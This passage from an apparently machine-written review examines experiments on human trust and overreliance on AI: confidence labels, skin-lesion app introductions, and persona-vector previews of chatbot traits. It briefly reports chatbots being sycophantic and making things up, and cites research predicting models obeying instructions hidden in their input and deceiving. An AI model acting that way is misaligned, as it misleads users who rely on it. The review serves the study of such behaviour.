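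One of their simplest interventions gave participants no information about the AI. When trust was high, participants saw the AI's answer and had to wait 10 seconds before making a final choice. This also reduced overreliance, which suggests that some mistakes happen because people too quickly accept answers whose errors they could have caught with a little thought.

### Confidence labels that may be wrong

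A confidence label warns users about each answer, even if they don't know where the AI tends to fail. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested what happens when such labels are wrong. Its 184 participants answered each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time, whereas people working alone in a pilot were right about 26% of the time.

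For eight puzzles, the confidence labels were well calibrated, with high confidence on right advice and low confidence on wrong advice. For seven, the labels were reversed. The advice on the other five was labelled medium confidence. Advice improved accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were calibrated and by 2 points when they were reversed.

The reversed labels increased both kinds of error. Fregosi and colleagues' index of automation bias, which rises as more people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with reversed ones. Their index of conservatism bias, which covers people who started with a wrong answer when the AI was right, rose from 0.54 to 6.29. A value above 1 means that more of these people kept the wrong answer than switched to the right one.

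Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed when the labels were miscalibrated, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 out of 4). A simpler explanation is that people followed confident advice and dismissed hesitant advice, whatever its quality. When the advice was wrong, a miscalibrated label was always confident, so the results fit both explanations. Participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the gap between 20 points and 2.

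The improvement with good labels was still large, and users needed no training. But it depended on the AI identifying accurately when it was likely to be wrong. When it did not, users had little protection. A lesson about where the AI is overconfident might have helped them, but the experiment did not test one.

### Knowing the pattern and being reminded of it

The traffic-light experiment comes closest to separating the effect of knowledge from that of reminders, because it tested lessons and recommendations alone and together. Lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, recommendations by 4.2, and the combination by only 2.7. If lessons supplied the knowledge and recommendations reminded people to use it, the combination should have done best. With 50 people in each group, the order could be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding recommendations makes lessons more effective.

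*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports different results from an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people had AI help during training, during the work itself, at both stages or at neither. Accuracy was 67.8% with no AI, 71.0% with help only in training, 75.5% with help only during the work, and 81.3% with help at both stages. The combined gain of 13.5 points was larger than the sum of the two separate gains. This suggests that AI help in training and AI help during the work can reinforce each other, but the training did not teach people where the AI failed, so the experiment did not test whether lessons about failures have the same effect.

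"Reminder" also covers several kinds of help. The people who wrote rules about Wikipedia topics had their own notes as a reminder, but they had to match each question to a rule themselves, and they often handed over the wrong questions. Cabrera and colleagues' notes were already matched to each case. That was enough for the woodpeckers, where people could find the right answer once they doubted the AI, but not for the problem reviews, where they apparently could not. The compulsory pause gave people time to think but no rule to apply.

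Some of the benefit of any note may therefore come from interrupting the user rather than from the information in the note. An experiment could measure this by comparing a specific failure rate with an equally prominent message that reads only "Please check this answer". If both reduced the acceptance of wrong answers equally, the failure rate would add nothing. Neither the traffic-light experiment nor Cabrera and colleagues' experiment included such a message.

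People may also learn from the notes over time where the AI fails. In the reviews task, people with notes started at about the same accuracy as people with only the AI, then improved by around 0.6 percentage points per item, or 18 points over the session. In the bird identification task, accuracy improved at half that rate. These findings were exploratory, and the notes stayed on the screen until the end, so participants may have learned where the AI failed or just how to use the notes. Removing the notes halfway through would have shown which.

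Whether a lesson comes before the work or beside each case matters most for failures that software cannot detect while the user is working. If a patient is unusual because of something the clinician knows but the record lacks, the system will not show a note beside that case. A lesson before the work that the AI does badly with such patients could still help, but only if the clinician remembers it and has another way to reach the diagnosis.

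## Example predictions and stated limits for a skin-lesion app

The developer of a mole-checking app is more likely to show new users a couple of sample predictions, perhaps with a warning about poor photographs, than lessons on where the app fails, which few people would work through. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested introductions of this kind on 418 adults in the UK. (XAI is explainable AI, which shows users something of how it reached an output.) The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand. They expected people who had seen the AI's limits to have the best-calibrated trust, and everyone's calibration to improve with experience.

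### Five introductions and 15 cases

Each participant saw 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each prediction came with a magnified photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score from 0 to 100, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. The reliability score reflected how similar the image was to those the AI had trained on. A low reliability score meant that the prediction deserved caution, even if the melanoma score was very high or very low.

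Participants then used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who best estimated accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus.

Everyone heard how accurate the system was overall and learned a rule of thumb for recognising melanomas. The introductions differed in what came next.

| Introduction | What participants saw | Average trust over the 15 cases (0–100) |
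| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | No sample predictions | 66.8 |
| Confident examples | Two predictions made with high confidence | 69.8 |
| Unconfident examples | Two predictions made with low confidence | 71.3 |
| Both | One of each | 71.2 |
| Both, plus limits | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction | 73.1 |

The researchers also created five sets of 15 cases and showed each participant one set, with the cases in random order. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, a very unconfident one, and cases where the cues conflicted, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. They picked nine cases in each set largely at random, so the AI did better on some sets than on others.

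### Calibration as a distance

Ventura and colleagues computed calibration as the distance between a participant's trust and a measure of the AI's performance. If a participant's trust averaged 70 and the AI was right on 12 of their 15 cases, or 80%, the distance was 10 points.

The researchers repeated this calculation with six benchmarks, including the overall accuracy announced in the introduction and, for the participant's own 15 cases, accuracy, precision (the share of the AI's melanoma verdicts that were right), recall (the share of melanomas it caught), and a score that combines precision and recall. They also applied the calculation to the accuracy estimates and to a 30-item trust questionnaire that participants completed after the task.

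This kind of distance is easy to interpret for the accuracy estimates, but less so for trust. Someone who sets a trust slider to 70 may mean "fairly trusting" and have no view on whether the AI is right 70% of the time. But participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so they barely separated the two ideas.

The measure also does not show whether people trusted right predictions more than wrong ones, because someone could score perfectly by giving every prediction the same rating. The researchers had a rating for every case, so they could have checked this, but their main analyses used each person's average. The data are public, so somebody could still check.

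### More information, slightly more trust

Confident and unconfident examples did not differ in their effect on trust or calibration. The unconfident examples are unlikely to have lowered trust by much, since average trust was 1.5 points higher after them, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

This is not very surprising, because a low-confidence prediction is not an error. The Berlin operators saw their aid give a wrong diagnosis, whereas these participants saw a prediction with a low score. That might even have reassured them, since it suggests that doubtful cases will come with a warning. The scores also appeared beside all 15 cases, so the examples taught people little they would not see anyway.

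People who had seen the limits trusted the AI about 6 points more than people who had seen no examples. This was the only statistically significant difference in trust during the task, and one would expect a warning to have the opposite effect. Similarly, students who read about their database tutor's restrictions expected more help from it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that stating a model's accuracy raised people's trust in its predictions even when the stated figure was only 50%. People may take openness as a sign of quality, or may feel more at ease with a system that someone has explained to them.

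The limits group, however, had also seen both kinds of example, so comparing it with the group that saw no examples cannot isolate the effect of the demonstration of limits. The fair comparison is with people who saw both kinds of example but no demonstration. Their trust was 1.9 points lower, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Answers to two check questions suggest that people had absorbed the demonstration, so it probably did not fail for lack of attention.

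### "Reliable" or "inconsistent"

The abstract says that stated limits reliably affected calibration on the case-by-case measures, while the discussion calls the differences inconsistent. "Inconsistent" is more accurate, because the limits group and the group without examples differed significantly on three of six benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. On the final questionnaire, they did not differ on any benchmark once the researchers had allowed for how trusting people were to begin with.

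A difference in calibration isn't necessarily an improvement. The limits group had higher trust, at 73 compared with 67, which would be better calibrated if the benchmark were 80% but worse if it were 60%.

It is also unclear what participants could have done with the information. The experiment's display came from an interactive tool that Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues describe in *SkinSplain*. Users can blur, rotate or brighten an image and watch the prediction change. In one of their examples, changing the blur and brightness altered how much weight the AI gave to irrelevant marks outside the lesion. They argue that people who understand which inputs they control can both get better predictions and judge them better.

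A warning about image quality makes sense for someone photographing their own arm, who can retake the picture in better light. Image quality is also the kind of circumstance that the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to describe. But participants in the experiment saw fixed images from the AI's test data, apparently with no added distortion. They could not retake the photographs and had no bad ones to be suspicious of, so the warning was of almost no use to them.

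### Thirteen more examples for everyone

After the introduction, all participants could try out the display by flipping through sample predictions. The median participant flipped 13 times. Some flips may have returned to a prediction the person had already seen, but a typical member of the "no examples" group had evidently looked at several predictions before starting.

The experiment compared browsing alone with browsing plus two hand-picked, annotated examples. That is a small addition, so the experiment may well have underestimated the effect of examples on someone who hasn't browsed. This weakens the null result for examples in general more than the comparison between confident and unconfident examples, although browsing could also have made that difference harder to detect.

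### Did the cases matter more than the introduction?

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people see during use matter more than what they hear in advance. They base this on the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation among participants is accounted for by the set of cases or the introduction they received.

| Measure | Explained by the set of cases | Added by the introduction |
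| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust during the task | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Final trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Calibration of trust during the task | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Calibration of estimated accuracy | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Calibration of the final questionnaire | 12.4% | 1.5% |

(The calibration figures are averages over the six benchmarks.)

For calibration, the set of cases appears to matter about ten times as much as the introduction. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in prediction quality. But most of the benchmarks are calculated from the set of cases, so the set would affect the distance from them even if participants had noticed no differences.

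Suppose everyone rates their trust in the AI at 70, whichever cases they see. The AI is right on 10 of the 15 cases in one set (67%) and 7 of the 15 in another (47%). Trust is then 3 points above accuracy for people who see the first set and 23 points above for people who see the second. The set explains 100% of the variance in calibration, the gap between trust and accuracy, even though the cases don't affect anyone's trust.

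Something like this happened in the final questionnaire. Which set people saw explained only 0.2% of the variance in their answers, but 12.4% of the variance in how far those answers were from the benchmarks. Nearly all of that 12.4% must come from differences between the sets' benchmarks, because the answers hardly differed between sets.

The first two rows of the table are a better guide to what influenced people. For trust, the set of cases and the introduction had about equal influence, at 6.4% and 5.4%. The cases have a modest advantage because only about half of the introduction's share came from differences that held across all five sets. The rest appeared in particular combinations of introduction and set. Both influences are small. People's prior inclination to trust automated systems predicted their answers to the final questionnaire much better than either did.

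### Fifteen predictions without answers

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they could not test this directly because their planned statistical models of calibration over time did not give usable estimates. They were able to measure trust, which fell by about 0.2 points per case, or roughly 3 points over the session.

This decline was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added the introductions to the model, and they took that to mean that experience no longer explained it. But the estimate stayed at 0.2 points per case and only became less precise, so a slight fall in trust is still the best guess. There is no indication of whether that fall was deserved.

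A large improvement in calibration would have been surprising, because nobody told the participants which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues knew the true diagnoses, but a participant who saw a confident, wrong prediction had only the photograph, the scores and a rule of thumb to judge it by. In this study, "experience" means having seen the AI's outputs without finding out which were wrong.

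Other experiments suggest that the missing answers matter. Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance on AI advisers tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and learned immediately whether they had judged correctly. Their judgments improved steadily, even in a version where high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who observed more errors used an AI tool less.

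However, giving people the answers does not guarantee better judgement. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), learning the outcomes made people trust an AI more, but it increased both overtrust and undertrust, and performance improved less than trust did.

Someone using a skin app at home is in much the same position as Ventura and colleagues' participants, and may wait weeks for a doctor's diagnosis or never seek one, so the result is probably realistic in that respect. It supports the claim that looking at a system's outputs does little to improve calibration, but not the claim that experience helps more than an introduction.

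### Ratings instead of decisions

A more basic limitation for studying overreliance is that participants never had to rely on the AI. They did not diagnose the lesion, accept or reject the prediction, or say whether they would see a doctor. Every outcome was self-reported, so the study has no rates of overreliance or underreliance to compare.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how much people rely on an AI. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or handed the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. They handed over only 35% of decisions, although the AI was wrong about 20% of the time and they were wrong on 44.8% of the mushrooms they classified themselves. Yet by the end, most reported a tendency to trust the AI.

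Researchers can also measure how much people rely on AI when judging skin lesions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 laypeople decide whether lesions were melanomas or moles, with and without an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. AI help raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Among those who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. Among those who saw explanations written by a language model, accuracy fell by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues did not test introductions, but giving participants Ventura and colleagues' five introductions before a similar task would show whether any of them reduced this drop.

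The closest existing test used a simpler preview. In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026) asked 83 doctors training in general practice to diagnose 50 images of skin lesions, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI suggestion. The researchers described the AI as more accurate for one block of images and less accurate for the other, though its suggestions were equally good in both.

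The description made no significant difference to how much the doctors relied on the AI or how accurate they were. They could tell to some extent when the AI was right, since their odds of switching to its answer were about twice as high in those cases, but the preview did not help them do this. The more favourable description raised their confidence in their own diagnoses from 6.81 to 7.05 out of 10, compared with 6.89 after the less favourable one.

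## A computed preview of a chatbot's personality

People who describe an AI system or pick examples of its work have to know how it behaves, and nobody knows this about a chatbot that a user has just invented. On platforms such as Character.AI, users write a few sentences about the companion they want and then start talking to it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that predicts such a chatbot's personality from measurements inside the language model and shows the user the prediction before the first message.

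### From a system prompt to a score

The user's sentences become the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions given to the language model before the conversation starts. These instructions can have unintended effects. For example, an instruction to be supportive might produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

The tool works with the language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which reflect both the token and the text before it. Like each photograph in the traffic-light experiment, the list marks a position on a map, but this map has thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to directions on the map. More empathetic responses, for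 example, tend to lie further in a particular direction.

To find the direction for empathy, Karny and colleagues had the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. Haiku also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. The researchers gave every combination of prompt and situation to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small open model behind the chatbots, which produced 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy in each response from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded responses that did not fit the prompt, such as those that scored below 50 when the prompt asked for compassion.

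They then averaged the activations over the tokens in each response, and over the remaining responses of each kind. Subtracting the detached average from the compassionate average gives a persona vector, which points from detached activations towards compassionate ones. Developers can also use persona vectors to change a model's behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting one from the activations while the model is running suppresses the trait.

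Karny and colleagues made persona vectors for eight traits: empathy, sociability, encouragement, humour, formality, toxicity, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up).

To score a new system prompt, the tool takes the activations at the prompt's last token, when the model has read all of it, and calculates how far they lie in the direction of the persona vector:

s = a·b / ‖b‖

Here a is the list of activations, b is the persona vector and ‖b‖ is its length. The dot product a·b multiplies each number in a by the matching number in b and adds the results. Dividing by ‖b‖ makes the score depend on the persona vector's direction and not on its length.

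### An example with two activations

Two activations are enough to show the calculation. Suppose compassionate responses average (5, 4) and detached responses average (2, 0). The persona vector is then b = (5 − 2, 4 − 0) = (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the activations at the end of a user's system prompt are a = (4, 2), the empathy score is

s = (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 20 / 5 = 4.

A prompt with activations of (0, 5) would also score 4, because differences at right angles to the persona vector don't affect the score. Two prompts with the same empathy score can therefore produce very different chatbots.

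Scores for different traits have different ranges, so the tool rescales them. For each trait, Haiku wrote 50 prompts that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. The tool divides positive scores by the highest score among these prompts, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest and lowest scores were 8 and −4, three users would see the following results.

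| Activations at the end of the prompt | Raw score | Rescaled score | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 | 50% empathetic |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 1 / 8 = 0.125 | 12.5% empathetic |
| (1, −2) | −1 | −1 / 4 = −0.25 | 25% unempathetic |

The tool displays the scores as a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges around the chatbot's avatar. The 16 wedges represent eight traits and their opposites, and a higher score makes a wedge longer. An inner ring marks desirable traits in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. Users can point at a wedge to see a definition and a percentage.

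Opposite traits share a scale, so when one scores above zero, the other is at zero. The opposite of "sycophantic" is "honest", so the chart can never show a chatbot as partly both.

### How well the scores track the prompts

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 more prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of strength. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line relationship with the requested level. An R² of 1 would mean that the scores rose perfectly in line with the level.

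R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The preview is therefore least dependable for hallucination, the trait most closely connected with accepting wrong answers. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce consistently on request, which is plausible because models usually make things up without being told to.

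The other figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the activations from whichever layer had the highest average R² on the same test prompts. Haiku wrote both those prompts and the ones behind the persona vectors, so the check does not measure how well the scores work for prompts that people write.

The scores also depended on the prompt's style. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this explanation does not fit well, because a prompt's score uses only its last token.

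A bigger limitation is that the check compared the scores with what each prompt asked for, not with what the chatbot then did. A model, especially a small one, may not follow its instructions. For a later experiment, reported in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the same researchers decided against using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because its conversational behaviour was inconsistent.

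### Forecasting behaviour from activations

Other research suggests that activations do contain useful information about later behaviour. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model could use activations to estimate the probability that a language model would refuse a request, behave sycophantically or obey instructions hidden in its input. The estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points.

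In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained software to forecast a model's average activations over an answer before the model produced its first token. The forecasts improved as the training set grew to 500,000 prompts. They also helped to predict four groups of behaviours, including deception, although some of the gains over using the prompt's activations directly were small. Some of the forecasts covered the range of answers a model might give to the same prompt. A preview based on these could show users how often a chatbot is likely to behave badly, which a single score for each trait cannot show.

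But He and Jiralerspong's software could use everything the model had read, including the user's question. A preview based on the system prompt alone can't account for what the user says, and much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on that.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three models moved from their usual character as helpful assistants during simulated conversations. The user's latest message predicted much of the variation in how far the next response would be from that character (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). The models stayed close to it when helping with code but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy. They had no system prompt, and a well-written one might have reduced this drift. Still, an emotional-support chatbot is likely to have many conversations of this kind, and a preview computed beforehand cannot take them into account.

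### One scale for each trait

The sunburst chart also depends on each trait being a single thing with a single opposite, which is doubtful for sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user excessively correspond to separate directions in a model's activations. They could strengthen or weaken either behaviour with little effect on the other. A chatbot that rarely flatters its user but readily accepts the user's mistakes might therefore get a low score on a single sycophancy scale.

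A trait and its opposite may not lie on the same line in a model's activations either. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a persona vector for altruism and tested it in a game where a model has $100 and decides how much to give away. Adding the vector to the model's activations raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Subtracting it did not reliably make the model more selfish, and subtracting large amounts raised the gifts.

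Sun and Zhang also found that adding a vector for forgiveness made a model's answers sound more forgiving, but made its choices less forgiving in several games. If empathy works in a similar way, a high score might mean that a chatbot will sound caring, but not that it will give good advice.

### Eighty people design a companion

Karny and colleagues tested their preview on 80 American adults, who each designed a chatbot to provide emotional support in difficult times. Participants picked an avatar and wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters. They then rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how well they could predict its unintended behaviour. For each of the eight traits, they also predicted where the chatbot would fall on a scale from 0 to 10 between the two opposites.

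After that, 42 participants saw the sunburst chart for their chatbot, while the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could change the system prompt. Changing it erased the conversation, and participants in the chart group then had to generate a new chart. At the end, everyone again rated their trust in the chatbot and their ability to predict its behaviour.

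### Eleven misjudged traits

The researchers compared participants' predictions with the tool's scores, treating each end of a scale as a separate trait. They left out "toxic" because no chatbot scored above zero on it. For 11 of the remaining 15 traits, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score.

Participants overestimated how honest, factual, encouraging, empathetic, funny and casual their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic, formal and serious they would be. They also slightly overestimated how antisocial their chatbots would be and slightly underestimated how respectful they would be.

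Karny and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, in which people overestimate good traits and underestimate bad ones. The errors for honesty and sycophancy fit that description, but the last two errors go the other way. Participants' predictions for "hallucinatory", "discouraging" and "unempathetic" were about right on average. The largest error was for "serious", which the researchers class as neutral.

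The errors for honesty and sycophancy are also partly the same error. Suppose someone rates a chatbot 8 on a scale from 0 (sycophantic) to 10 (honest), which the researchers would convert to 60% honest and 0% sycophantic. If the tool scores the chatbot as 20% sycophantic, and therefore 0% honest, the person's one wrong prediction counts as both overestimating honesty by 60 points and underestimating sycophancy by 20. Three of the eight scales each contributed two misjudged traits in this way, and the other five contributed one each.

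Participants who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it. This was true of all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. In Lee and See's terms, the participants had reasonable resolution but poor calibration.

It is less clear whether the participants were at fault for the poor calibration, because that depends on the tool's scale having the right zero point. In the example with two activations, the average detached response, at (2, 0), has a score of (2 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 1.2. The formula's zero is not halfway between the two kinds of response, so the chart would show a prompt with these activations as slightly empathetic. Rescaling does not correct this, because it stretches each half of the scale but leaves zero where it was.

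If the real scale for humour has a similar offset towards "serious", participants would appear to overestimate how funny their chatbots were and underestimate how serious they were, even if their predictions were perfect. The check with Haiku's prompts could not have revealed such an offset, because R² measures how closely scores follow a line, not where the line crosses zero. People and the tool agreed about which chatbots had more of a trait but disagreed about how much they had, and the check supports the tool's scores only for the first kind of comparison.

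The response scales may have added to the disagreement. Karny and colleagues point out that each scale had only five steps between its middle and either end, which may have made predictions look more extreme than participants intended.

To find out whether the participants or the tool was wrong, the researchers would need to measure how the chatbots behaved. They saved every conversation, so independent raters could score the chatbots' replies for honesty, humour and the other traits. Comparing participants' predictions with those scores would measure behavioural calibration more directly.

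### More trust and the same chatbots

Participants who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. At the end, they reported more trust in their chatbots than participants who had not seen it, but the other outcomes were similar in the two groups.

| Outcome | Without the chart | With the chart | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust after the chat (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |
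| Reached the character they wanted (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Different system prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |

The final chatbots did not differ significantly between the groups on any trait. If the chart had alerted people to unexpected sycophancy, some of them would probably have rewritten their prompts to make their chatbots less sycophantic, and the groups would have differed on that trait. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the research, Pataranutaporn takes the result to mean that "transparency alone is not enough".

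Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since most sensible prompts would produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot. Participants without the chart were already very satisfied, so they had little reason to make changes. Revising also took time and erased the conversation, and several participants complained that ten minutes was too short. The chart did not show which words in the prompt had caused a problem. One participant who saw it found that changing the prompt altered the character more than expected, which made small adjustments difficult.

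The number of revisions is also a crude measure of whether the chart was useful. The chart gives people a reason to revise only when it shows something they don't want, such as a long red wedge, so an average over everyone could hide its effect. The researchers recorded every prompt and score, so they could check whether people with worrying charts revised more often than people in the other group whose chatbots had similar scores.

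### Did the preview create false confidence?

The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak, so these results do not establish that previews create false confidence, even though people trusted their chatbots more without having improved them.

The participants who saw the chart had trusted their chatbots somewhat more even before seeing it, though this difference was not significant (p = .193). Going by the test results, the gap was about 0.29 standard deviations before the chart and 0.46 after the chat, so more than half of the final gap may have been there from the start.

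A fairer test is whether trust changed more in one group than in the other, and the difference was not significant (p = .437). Karny and colleagues describe the groups as following similar trajectories to different endpoints, and the simplest explanation is that they also started at different points. With 80 participants, the estimate is imprecise. The results are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in trust to an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the chart may have raised trust, but this experiment does not establish that it did.

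The difference in final trust was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of the two groups' questionnaire answers. If the groups differed only by chance and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below .05 would be 40%. The comparisons overlap, so 40% is only a rough guide. But a common correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below .005, and the p-value for final trust was .042.

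Even a real increase in trust would not necessarily be false confidence. None of the chatbots scored above zero for toxicity, so a participant who had worried about creating a cruel companion might reasonably have felt reassured. The experiment did not measure how trustworthy the chatbots were, so it cannot show that any extra trust was excessive.

If people had gained false confidence, they should also have felt better able to predict their chatbots, but there is no clear sign that they did. After the chat, the groups gave similar ratings of their ability to predict unintended behaviour in general (p = .525) and harmful behaviour in particular (p = .440). The changes in these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either.

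It is unknown whether people's predictions actually improved. Participants predicted their chatbots' traits only once, before anyone saw a chart, so the 11 misjudged traits come from predictions made without a preview. The researchers could have asked for a second set of predictions after showing the chart. In their 2026 experiment, they collected predictions while participants could see the chart.

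The experiment also did not measure overreliance. With an emotional-support chatbot, overreliance might mean following bad advice about a relationship or believing a false statement about a medicine. Participants talked freely with their chatbots, with no staged errors and no decisions to make.

One participant's comments suggest how a preview might help. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, but saw from the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise them. The chatbot then gave false information, and the participant noticed. The chart may have made this person more watchful, or they may have spotted the mistake anyway.

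### The case for informed consent

Karny and colleagues argue that the preview did not make people overconfident. They think people trusted their chatbots more because they could see how their instructions affected the model, but did not come to believe they had more control over it. They conclude that transparency is valuable because it supports informed consent, even if it does not guarantee control.

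A preview may be useful even if it doesn't change behaviour. Someone might see that a companion is likely to flatter them and decide they want it anyway, just as people buy sweets after reading the label. If success were measured by counting revised prompts, that decision would count as a failure of the preview, even though the person understood and accepted the risk.

Consent is informed only if the information is accurate and the person understands it. The hallucination score is weak, the scores' zero points are uncertain, and nobody has compared the scores with the chatbots' replies in this experiment. The researchers also did not test whether participants could read the chart correctly. Participants gave it high ratings for helpfulness, but people can misread a chart they find helpful.

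People may also have responded more to having a chart than to what it showed. Users of the email assistant accepted it more readily when they had a control slider, although moving the slider apparently changed nothing. Researchers could test for a similar effect by showing some participants a chart for someone else's chatbot. If trust rose just as much with the wrong chart, the increase would have little to do with what the chart showed.

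## A one-time preview compared with a continuously updated display

A chart computed from a system prompt describes a chatbot before anyone has spoken to it. The chatbot's behaviour can change during the conversation, which researchers call behavioural drift. Lu and colleagues found that how far a model strays from its usual character depends more on the user's latest message than on how far it had already strayed, so one message may be enough to make the chart out of date.

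For their 2026 experiment, Karny and colleagues built a display that updates the chart throughout the conversation. They compared it with a single chart and with no chart.

### Two sessions and two chatbots

The 246 American participants each completed two sessions. In the first, nobody saw a chart, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. In the second, 81 people again saw no chart, 85 saw a single chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message.

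Both sessions followed the same procedure. Participants read the chatbot's system prompt and predicted six of its traits on scales from −10 to +10. They then chatted freely with it for ten minutes and rated the same traits based on the conversation. The scales contrasted empathetic with unempathetic, respectful with toxic, honest with sycophantic, platonic with romantic, human-like with robotic, and sophisticated with simplistic.

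Participants did not write the two system prompts this time. One prompt made the chatbot a formal assistant that always obeyed the user. The other gave it a bold, independent persona willing to play any character. Each participant used one chatbot in each session, and the researchers varied the order.

Below its changing chart, the updated display had a panel that plotted the history of one trait at a time, so users could see whether the chatbot was moving steadily towards sycophancy, say, or going back and forth. After each message, the software also flagged the trait whose score had changed most, using pulsing marks and a notice in the chat.

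The scores again came from persona vectors, now from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The software read the activations at the last token of the user's latest message, just before the model replied. The updated display therefore gave a series of short-range forecasts, while the single chart had to cover the whole conversation. In the researchers' checks, the scores followed the trait levels requested in test prompts more closely than in 2025, with R² between 0.90 and 0.95 for all six traits.

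### How the researchers measured error

To compare ratings with scores, the researchers divided each rating by 10, so that both ran from −1 to 1. They then calculated the root mean squared error over the six traits:

error = √(sum of the six squared gaps / 6)

A gap is the difference between the participant's rating and the model's internal score. The table shows an invented participant, and each row names the trait at the positive end of its scale.

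| Trait | Rating | Rating ÷ 10 | Internal score | Gap | Gap squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathetic | +7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Honest | +6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Respectful | +8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Human-like | +3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Platonic | +9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Sophisticated | +8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The squared gaps add up to 2.16. Dividing by six gives 0.36, and the square root of that is an error of 0.60. Squaring gives large gaps far more weight, so the gap of 0.8 for "platonic" adds 16 times as much to the total as the gap of 0.2 for "human-like".

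The score changes during a conversation, so the researchers used the initial score from the system prompt, the last score, and the average over all turns. They regard the average as the best match for the ratings after the chat because they had asked people to judge the whole conversation.

### Less accurate after ten minutes of conversation

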